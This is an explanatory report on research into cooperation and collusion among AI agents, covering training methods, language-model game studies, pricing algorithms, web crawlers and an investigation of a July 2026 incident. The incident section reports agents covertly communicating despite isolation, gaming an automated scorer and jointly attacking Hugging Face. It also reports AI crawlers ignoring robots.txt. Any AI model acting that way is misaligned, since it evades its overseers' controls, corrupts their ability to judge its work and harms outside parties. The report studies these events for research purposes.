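Piche and colleagues wanted an agent that would cooperate but also defend itself. They started from the older idea that an agent should account for its partners' learning, which ordinary learners, like the agents in Gathering, don't do. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and five co-authors published LOLA, an algorithm that works out how the agent's behaviour affects its partner's next learning step and adjusts the agent's policy accordingly. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, and for a model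 with 7 billion parameters that square is about 49 billion billion.

Advantage Alignment achieves a similar effect with less computation. It assumes that the more the partner values an action, the more often it chooses that action. The agent can then influence the partner's behaviour by changing how much the partner's actions are worth to the partner. If being generous to the agent leads to good results for the partner, the partner will learn to be generous.

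The method relies on the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better the action does than the agent's average from the same situation. Let Aₜ be the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ its partner's. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγ Bₜ (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The bracket is positive if the agent has done well recently and negative if it has done badly.

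Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. For simplicity, β and γ are 1 and only one earlier round counts. If the agent's advantage in that round was 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training makes cooperation more likely. If it was −2, the total is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, so training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when earlier rounds went well for the agent and to stop helping when they went badly, which is close to tit-for-tat.

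The table gives average payoffs per round for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first number belongs to the first agent named.

| Pairing | Splitting items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
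| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached about 86% of the highest possible total when they split items with each other, and lost only a little to greedy agents. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these agents and trained a new model to get as much reward as possible against it. The new model learned to cooperate because no other strategy got it more reward.

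The last row of the table matters for alignment because the trained agent took advantage of a partner that always cooperated. In Dafoe's terms, the method improved the agent's cooperative skill but left it without much of a cooperative disposition. This suits a delegate meant to serve its principal, but it gives little protection to a trusting person on the other side of the deal.

The method is also unreliable so far. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the team trained another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The agent also needs access to its partner's advantages during training, though not afterward. This is easy to arrange when the partner is a copy of the agent, but rival companies would be unlikely to share such information.

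DeepMind's work had a modest part in this, as its Melting Pot games helped test the method but were not its source. Juan Duque, Milad Aghajohari and others developed the method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) and tried it on small agents, partly in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game about overpicking. Their best agent out of ten runs scored 1.63 on a normalised scale and beat every other algorithm they compared. Other researchers later applied the method to language models.

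Other researchers have tried to simplify learning-aware training. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, Mila and other Canadian institutions, avoids some of LOLA's difficult mathematics by letting agents act on long histories that contain traces of how their partners learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, go further by assuming nothing about how partners learn. Their agents train against a wide variety of partners and learn to work out during a game whom they are facing and how best to respond. Both papers use sequence models, the broad family of networks that includes language models. If the second approach works at a larger scale, varied training partners might largely replace the special formula used in Advantage Alignment.

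### How models play without further training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. It also describes GPT-4 defecting permanently after the other player defected once.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Toronto and other institutions, found the reverse in newer models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four dilemmas. When the game was played only once, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly always. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

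Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, which in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The models that defected were following instructions, so their choices don't show that newer models are less kind. The game in the older experiment lasted 100 rounds, so cooperating could earn a model more points.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues at two universities in Ho Chi Minh City and at Teesside University in England left the goal unstated in most of their tests and got very different behaviour. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and each can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

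If each player contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal at p = ½, so a group does better to contribute nothing when the risk is lower and to meet the target exactly when it is higher. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90%, and in none when it was 10%.

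Four of the five language models gave about the same amount at every positive level of risk. The result at zero risk was surprising, since giving then protects nobody and only costs the giver money. The table shows how many of its 40 units each model gave in three situations. In the last column, the model played with five scripted partners who gave nothing, so the group could never reach the target.

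| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, told that only its own cash mattered | With partners who gave nothing, before and after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.7, then 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.6, then 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5, then 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 17.8, then 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 19.6, then 11.1 |

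The best response to partners who never give is to give nothing, and no model did so consistently. Some early giving is reasonable, because the models were not told that their partners followed a script. If a model gives 2 units in each of the first six rounds, the pool holds 12. Even if all six players then gave the maximum for four rounds, the pool would reach only 108, short of the target. Claude, Gemini and GPT had almost stopped giving by the time the target was out of reach. Qwen and Grok kept giving after that, and nothing their partners might still have done could justify it. However, the prompt did not show the running total, and they may have added it up wrongly.

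Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games with scripted partners of various kinds. The models played perfectly in 186 games, and in all of them the best response was the equal share the models tended to give anyway. When asked in separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the strategy that paid better at each level of risk, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. Of the five models, only GPT moved from low contributions at low risk to the equal share at high risk, and only after the researchers told it that only its own cash mattered.

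The small-network experiments had nothing like these fixed habits, because their agents had no habits until the rewards produced them. Fixed habits also make cooperation among copies of a model look better than it is. Groups of six Geminis met the target in every game, but they gave exactly the required amount, which left no margin for error. Qwen usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When a Qwen player replaced one of the Geminis, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

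The missing goal makes the results harder to interpret, since an agent with no instructions from a principal can't fail to follow them. Together, the two studies suggest that the same kind of model may share by default and defect when told to look after itself. Researchers who test only one of these prompts will learn little about how the model behaves under the other.

### Contracts, mediators, reputation and talk

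Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to get selfish models to cooperate. They compared arrangements that game theorists have studied for decades, several of which also appear in the 2020 cooperative AI agenda.

A contract works like the fine on heavy fishing, except that the money goes to the other player. For example, a player who defects against a cooperator might have to compensate them.

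A mediator plays on behalf of any player who delegates to it. It could announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and is better when the other player also delegates.

The language models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The researchers also had models play repeatedly with the same partner, or with a new partner each round whose record they could see. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defected, and 1 is the average payoff if everyone cooperated. The right-hand column shows the results after a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually took over the population.

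| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of the partner's partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection is also stable. In practice, their results differed greatly. Reputation did worst, and the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history. Giving the models more information about the past made the results slightly worse.

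Selection for higher earnings almost eliminated cooperation when there was no special arrangement, but the same pressure made cooperation almost perfect under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern selfish agents through institutions, but the experimenters provided the hardest part, enforcement, by having software carry out every contract and mediator's plan without fail.

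An average score can also hide a poor result for one player. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 in the mixed population and Claude earned 0.56. A player can earn more than 1 because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice, which its principal might not appreciate.

Newer models generally made better use of these arrangements than GPT-4o. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. These results give some support to Christiano and Shulman's expectation that cooperative skill will grow with general ability, but the evidence is limited because the experiments covered only six models and even the newer ones handled reputation badly.

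Sometimes a single word is enough to get language models to cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), both at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, tested four open models in a four-player Stag Hunt. Four different models playing together cooperated 0% of the time in silence and 96.7% of the time when each could send one word first. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time in silence and 100% with the message. This fits the 2020 agenda's account of Stag Hunt as a game in which talk should be enough to produce cooperation.

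Communication helped less when players' interests diverged. In a public goods game, players contributed tokens to a pot that was multiplied and shared out, and they could also pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because others exploited and punished players who announced good intentions. With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.

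The second of these results is weaker than it looks, because communication worked perfectly in a version of the game where players had no reason to hold back. If four players share the pot equally, as is usual in this game, a multiplier of 1.6 returns 0.4 of each token to the player who gave it. A multiplier of 4 returns the whole token, so players lose nothing by giving and there is no dilemma.

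Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a series of increasingly complicated games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' next instructions. Players who went through the whole series earned 27.4% less in the final game than players who had no preparation. The early games were very short Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players learned from them that cooperation fails, and they applied that lesson to a longer game where cooperation could have worked.

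When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice to think carefully, the average payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1, above the 211.7 of the group that had no lessons. The content of the lessons therefore lowered the payoff. But the reported cooperation rate was zero with both the lessons and the generic advice, so the higher payoff can't have come from what the study counted as cooperation. The comparison also leaves open whether a course that began with Stag Hunt would have taught something better.

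### Large groups and the pressure to be selfish

Most of these experiments used two to six players, but a popular assistant could have millions of users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a way to study larger groups with few resources. Willis, Zhao and Yali Du are at King's College London, and Leibo, the fourth author, is at both King's and Google DeepMind.

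The researchers asked each model to describe a strategy and then turn the description into a program, rather than asking it for every move. The programs could play thousands of games with very little computation, and people could read them before use. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in total. Because the researchers asked for the two attitudes outright, using words such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic", the experiment tests how models interpret a user's instructions, not what they prefer.

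The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, group size made a large difference. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 |
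|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of this follows from the rules of the public goods game. A contribution of 1 doubles in value and is split equally among the whole group, so a player who contributes 1 loses 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users may then copy its success. A group of 64 will hardly ever consist entirely of cooperators by chance.

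The models' "selfish" strategies differed quite a lot. Gemini's still cooperated a good deal in the public goods game, and groups made up entirely of them did well. Groups made up entirely of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. Yet in groups of 64, selfish GPT ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. This matches Dafoe's prediction that principals would abandon a delegate that was too soft. But the simulation assumes that users copy whoever earns more, and it leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any wish to behave decently, so it doesn't show how real customers choose.

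Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in populations of different sizes, but kept six players in every game. In a population of six, where the same agents always played together, the lowest contributor, Qwen, did best. At 90% risk, groups then met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini's equal contributions at moderate and high risk. This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Willis and colleagues, who increased the number of players in each game, which makes every player's contribution matter less.

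### Clean Up and Commons Harvest with newer models

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating DeepMind's experiments. The researchers rebuilt two Melting Pot games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, for language models. Three of the four are at King's College London, the University of Liverpool or the Alan Turing Institute, and the fourth is Leibo.

They also hid some of the rules. In the new Clean Up, an agent has to combine two tools in the right order to remove a particular kind of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of combinations. In the new Commons Harvest, apples of different colours and ripeness vary in value and in how well they grow back. Five agents played each game five times in a row under the same hidden rules. They could not talk to each other, but each kept notes from one round to the next.

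Eight models took part, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Almost all of them earned more in Clean Up the second time, once they had learned some of the rules. Then the cleaning became less evenly shared. Guo and colleagues measured this with an "effective number of cleaners",

1/(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the cleaning. It equals 5 if everyone does the same amount. If one agent does 80% and the others do 5% each, it is about 1.5. The number fell over time for nearly every model. Some agents noted that the others were already cleaning and decided to concentrate on apples. In several teams, total cleaning and payoffs then fell as well.

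In Commons Harvest, every team stripped the orchard bare before the end. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer than other teams because they worked out that they should let apples grow back. But their restraint weakened from the third attempt on, as the agents saw others taking the apples they had left. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

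The loss of cooperation resembles what happened in Piche and colleagues' training, although here nobody changed the models' parameters. The agents became more selfish just by keeping notes on what had worked. A developer who tested only the first round of play would have missed the change.

Guo and colleagues then had five different models play together. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning even though two of the others almost stopped, and the team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In Commons Harvest, one careful agent could not save the orchard from the other four, and Claude soon stopped trying to.

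DeepMind's 2018 experiments had shown the same difference between the game about cleaning a river and the one about sparing an orchard. The difference comes from the games themselves, so it unsurprisingly holds for very different players. Agents have also made progress in Cleanup, where ordinary agents in 2018 did badly without a built-in sense of guilt but Claude Opus 5.5 cleaned the river without one. The language-model study used only three sets of hidden rules for each game, which is enough to show the pattern but not to rank similar models with confidence.

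Cooperating with strangers is also still difficult for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that some entries in the contest after Melting Pot did very well in particular scenarios, but few did well across different settings and partners. The better ones tended to be good at persuasion, following norms and adapting. Several of Melting Pot's creators, including Leibo, had built Concordia, the software the contest used.

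### How close the tested models are to the frontier

The main studies differ in their connection to DeepMind and in how recent their models are.

| Study | Connection to DeepMind | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Adapts a game that Leibo and Lanctot helped to design | Mainly Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2024 |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | No DeepMind author | Four open models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or more, from 2024 |
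| Tewolde and colleagues | No DeepMind author | Mostly 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Willis and colleagues | Leibo is a co-author | Small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Huynh and colleagues | No DeepMind author | Models suited to large-scale use, such as GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Guo and colleagues | Leibo is a co-author; rebuilds two Melting Pot games | Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol |

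Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, was clearly among the most capable available a month later. Most of the other studies used small models or limited how much the models could reason, largely to save money. This is a problem for claims about what advanced AI will do, since Opus 5.5 behaved noticeably better than the cheaper models in the same games. It is less of a problem for Huynh and colleagues, who deliberately picked models that a company might use to run large numbers of agents.

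The gap between the models studied and frontier models is widest in training experiments. The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy comes from small open models, and the successful remedy was tested on a single model that is about two years old. Outside researchers can watch a closed frontier model such as Opus 5.5 play a game, but they have no access to its parameters, so only its developer could run the same training experiment on it.

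## What AI systems have done in real markets and networks

Researchers designed all the games described so far, so the results can't show whether deployed AI systems cause the same harms. Evidence about deployed systems comes from software that sets prices, from automated traffic and submissions that burden websites and volunteers, and from an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

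### Petrol prices in Germany

Competitors can keep prices high without agreeing to, as long as each expects the others to answer a price cut with one of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion, and fast software can make it easier.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn 3 a day when both charge a high price and 1 a day when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts earns 5 a day until its rival responds. Both then charge the low price for three days before returning to the high one. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting brings in an extra 2 a day for seven days and then costs 2 a day for three, a net gain of 8. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is less than 0.1 and the cost is still 6, so the station loses money by undercutting.

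Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, explain the design in an article with the same title. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred it from four signs:

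- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it reacted to local weather

"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" counted a German gas station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two measures of its pricing behavior showed their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

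Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't. For example, a good manager might adopt it and also raise profits in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and used that prediction to estimate the software's effect. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them.

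| Stations | Effect on profit margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopting | Up almost 40%, compared with markets where none adopted |

These are changes in margins, which are much smaller than prices. If a station's margin is 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase in that margin adds 4 cents to the price of a litre.

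Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A 2020 draft of the study found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn. But the draft used a looser rule that counted about 30% of stations as adopters, so the delay may have been different for the stations in the final version.

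This is strong evidence that the software raised margins where stations compete, and fairly strong evidence that it did so by weakening competition. The evidence that the algorithms learned to collude is weaker. A brand that introduced the software might have changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. The researchers also didn't know whether rival stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier could have been coordinating its customers. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

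Simulations had already shown that learning algorithms could collude. The draft cites two studies, one by Emilio Calvano and colleagues and one by Timo Klein, in which sellers that used Q-learning settled on high prices and punished rivals that cut theirs. Gathering's agents used a version of the same method, but they failed to cooperate and learned to shoot at each other. The sellers did learn to cooperate, and their high prices would leave customers worse off.

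### Batteries that share bidding software

The newest evidence comes from Australia's electricity market. Large batteries there store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, mostly in the evening. Their owners usually leave the bidding to software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle the bidding for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

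Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether a battery protects the profits of competitors that use the same software. In simplified form, the test asks which value of λ best explains bids that maximise

owner's profit + λ × profit of other owners' batteries on the same software.

If λ is 0, each battery works only for its owner. If λ is 1, the batteries behave as if one company owned them all. Suppose selling more power would earn a battery's owner 100 but, by lowering the price, cost other customers of the same software 150. The battery should sell if λ is 0 and hold back if λ is 1.

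Eschenbaum could see the actual bids and recalculate the market outcome under different ones. In the evening peak, his estimate of λ was close to 1 when one supplier's software controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below 30% he found no sign of the effect, and above 70% a single owner held too much of the capacity for the test to work. As a check, he built 500 comparison groups from batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

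The estimated cost to consumers is modest, at $5.5 million a year. The finding matters more for how authorities measure competition, because they would normally treat these batteries as independent.

The bidding case is probably better evidence of joint profit-seeking than the petrol study, since the bids and the market rules are visible. But it doesn't show how the software came to behave this way. It also may not involve separate agents cooperating, because one supplier's program bidding for several owners is closer to a single decision maker with several clients.

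*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, calls the evidence that pricing software raises prices "now substantial". It cites Musolff, who found that repricing on Amazon follows patterns consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology. But Brown and MacKay's theoretical model produces higher prices even without collusion, so a price rise alone is weak evidence of collusion.

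Other evidence is less alarming. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could delegate their pricing to an algorithm capable of sustaining collusion. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this made the market more collusive. Brazil's competition authority investigated Aprix, which supplies fuel-pricing software, and settled the case in April 2026 without a finding of collusion, as Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026) reports. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), economists still dispute how large the threat is outside the German petrol market.

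### Crowded websites and tired volunteers

AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, are a closer match to Harvest, where agents strip a shared orchard. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots accounted for 35% of its pageviews but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot's pageview generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from copies stored near them. Crawlers request everything, including rarely read pages that have to come from the main data centre.

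Wikimedia's bandwidth for images and other media grew by 50% from January 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia's resources and infrastructure capacity*. The Wikimedia Foundation attributes the increase largely to programs that collect images for AI models (post reprinted in The Signpost, 2025).

Small sites are less able to absorb this traffic. The Community Science Institute, which publishes water-quality data for New York State, received more than 150,000 page hits in 20 days. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots made 80–95% of them, and reports that they slowed the site for human visitors. The estimate relies on how regular and repetitive the requests were, so it is less certain than a count of bots that identify themselves. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that accidentally took down small code-hosting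 sites as a real case of AI systems degrading a shared resource.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested AI services that look up web pages to answer users' questions. They built their own websites, asked the services about pages on them, and recorded every request. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Anthropic's service read the file, but OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. None of the services waited when a server signalled them to delay further requests. xAI's typically sent six requests per question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one.

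OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. This closely resembles the assistant that books every restaurant in town, because each request serves a user who wants an answer while the load falls on the website. The fine on heavy fishing worked because it was enforced, and nothing enforces robots.txt. The test is strong evidence of how the services behave, but it can't measure the total harm they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reduce the load by reusing stored pages to answer other people's questions.

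The crawlers only partly fit the theory. Agents that strip an orchard in Harvest lose their own food supply, whereas a company whose crawler slows down a small site loses little. The company has a dilemma only to the extent that it needs the site to stay online and open to crawlers. Most of the harm falls on the site's owner and readers, who have no part in the decision. The crawlers may also be ordinary programs that follow their owners' settings and have learned nothing about other crawlers.

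In open-source projects, the shared resource is different: it is the maintainers' time. The curl project, led by Daniel Stenberg, makes a widely used program for transferring data. It received so many worthless AI-generated security reports that it stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk was no longer a problem but that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. About 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At April's confirmation rate, that would mean roughly one real vulnerability a week and about six other reports to investigate.

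Not all of this is overuse, because a correct report makes curl safer for everyone. But reports have increased faster than the maintainers' capacity to handle them. The effect of AI is also hard to isolate, because curl ended its rewards and changed its reporting system twice within a few months.

As far as anyone can count it, AI-written code has not swamped these projects in the same way. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind heavily used software and found that the share of changes openly marked as AI-made rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. RedMonk, an analyst firm, found less than 1% in 15 important projects during the first half of 2026. Both are minimum figures because many people don't disclose using AI. They also cover only accepted code, so they don't measure the time maintainers spent rejecting the rest.

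### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

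Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given one of these. An automated scorer decided which agents passed, so a general way of fooling it would help them all. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had cheated, but METR believes OpenAI had not built that check.

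The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents risked failing their own task, or deliberately ended their run, to get information for what they called the "collective". This looks like the opposite of the greedy behaviour that Piche and colleagues produced through training, but agents sometimes volunteered after concluding that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they expected to lose very little.

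The incident fits the definition of collusion, since the agents cooperated at the expense of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's ability to judge their work. It was much simpler than the deal Yudkowsky imagined between two superintelligences, because the agents wanted the same thing and so had little to bargain over and no need for binding promises. Most of the activity came from one unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary Greenblatt (2026) published the next day under the same title. This is consistent with the idea that copies of one model may cooperate more easily, but also with the simpler explanation that the agents shared an obstacle.

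The record is unusually good because the investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They acknowledge that their investigation was limited because they spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI redact information that wasn't public. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

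The evidence about causes is much weaker, because this was one incident with no comparison group, and an agent's stated reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If they earned more reward by doing so, training may have reinforced the habit, but the investigation didn't cover that period.

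### Whether the same research can help with both problems

The colluding sellers and the OpenAI agents had no trouble cooperating. Making them better at it would not have helped the drivers or Hugging Face, and might have left both worse off. Both cases therefore support the warnings about collusion more than they show a need for agents that can escape social dilemmas.

One reasonable reply is that anyone who wants to prevent collusion also has to understand how groups of agents behave. Quick retaliation can stop fishing companies from emptying a lake and petrol stations from cutting prices. A researcher who knows what sustains restraint in the first case has a good idea of what to disrupt in the second, such as how quickly rivals can respond. Willis and colleagues argue for testing language models' collective behaviour as well as their individual abilities.

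Clark and Ershov suggest something similar for pricing. Competition authorities could run an algorithm through simulated markets and flag it if it punished rivals for lowering prices. In effect, this would be Melting Pot with a different score, based on how customers fared.

This is a good argument for the methods, but a weaker one for the experiments DeepMind ran. In Gathering, Cleanup and Harvest, an agreement within the group could not harm anyone outside it. Melting Pot recorded how its background agents fared, but left this out of the main score. The simulations that best anticipated the petrol result came from economists, who were looking for collusion from the start.

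The July incident is a stronger reason to study groups, because a test of one agent could not have shown what 1,200 agents would do once they found each other. A useful test would give many copies of a model an impossible task and a channel they were not supposed to use, then count how many joined in and how many refused or reported it.

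## Whether the published record shows alignment work or capability work

Between 2017 and 2022, DeepMind's multi-agent researchers said they wanted to understand societies, make agents more intelligent, and help people and machines cooperate. They did not present their work as alignment research. But researchers write for particular readers, and their results can have uses they never had in mind, so it also matters who used the work and how AI safety researchers classified it.

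### Social life as a route to intelligence

In the 2017 post about Gathering and Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues hoped that testing policies on simulated groups would make systems such as the economy easier to understand and control. Some of these groups were made up of artificial agents, which is the closest the post comes to a safety aim.

Two years later, Leibo, Lanctot and Graepel, writing with Hughes, gave a very different reason. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), which they subtitled a manifesto, they argued that learners can become more intelligent by having to deal with one another.

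One example from the published research is a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the person finds it, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

Like the solitary player, an agent alone in a simulated world stops improving once it has mastered that world, and researchers then have to build it a new one. Leibo and his co-authors call this bottleneck the "problem problem". Other learners can supply new problems without any extra design. Suppose agent A settles on a strategy. Agent B has to work out the best response and learn to carry it out, move by move. Once B succeeds, A's strategy gets less reward than before, so A has to learn something new.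 An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that learners create for each other in this way.

The series may repeat without either player improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the other to play paper, which teaches the first to play scissors, and eventually both return to their original strategies. Programs that learn by playing against themselves therefore usually practise against many varied past versions of themselves.

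Social dilemmas are useful to this argument because solving one tends to create another. A village can save its pasture by fining anyone who overgrazes. Suppose the villager who imposes the fine loses 1, and the healthier pasture is worth 0.5 to each of five villagers. The village as a whole gains 1.5, but whoever imposes the fine ends up 0.5 worse off, so everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. The village can hire a watchman to impose the fines, but then someone has to supervise him. Leibo and his co-authors suggest that groups can keep facing larger and more complex problems of this kind, and so keep learning.

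In 2018, Hughes and colleagues ran an experiment in which envious agents fined those that picked too many apples, and presented it as research on how cooperation arises. A paper published a year later included the experiment among its evidence about where intelligence comes from.

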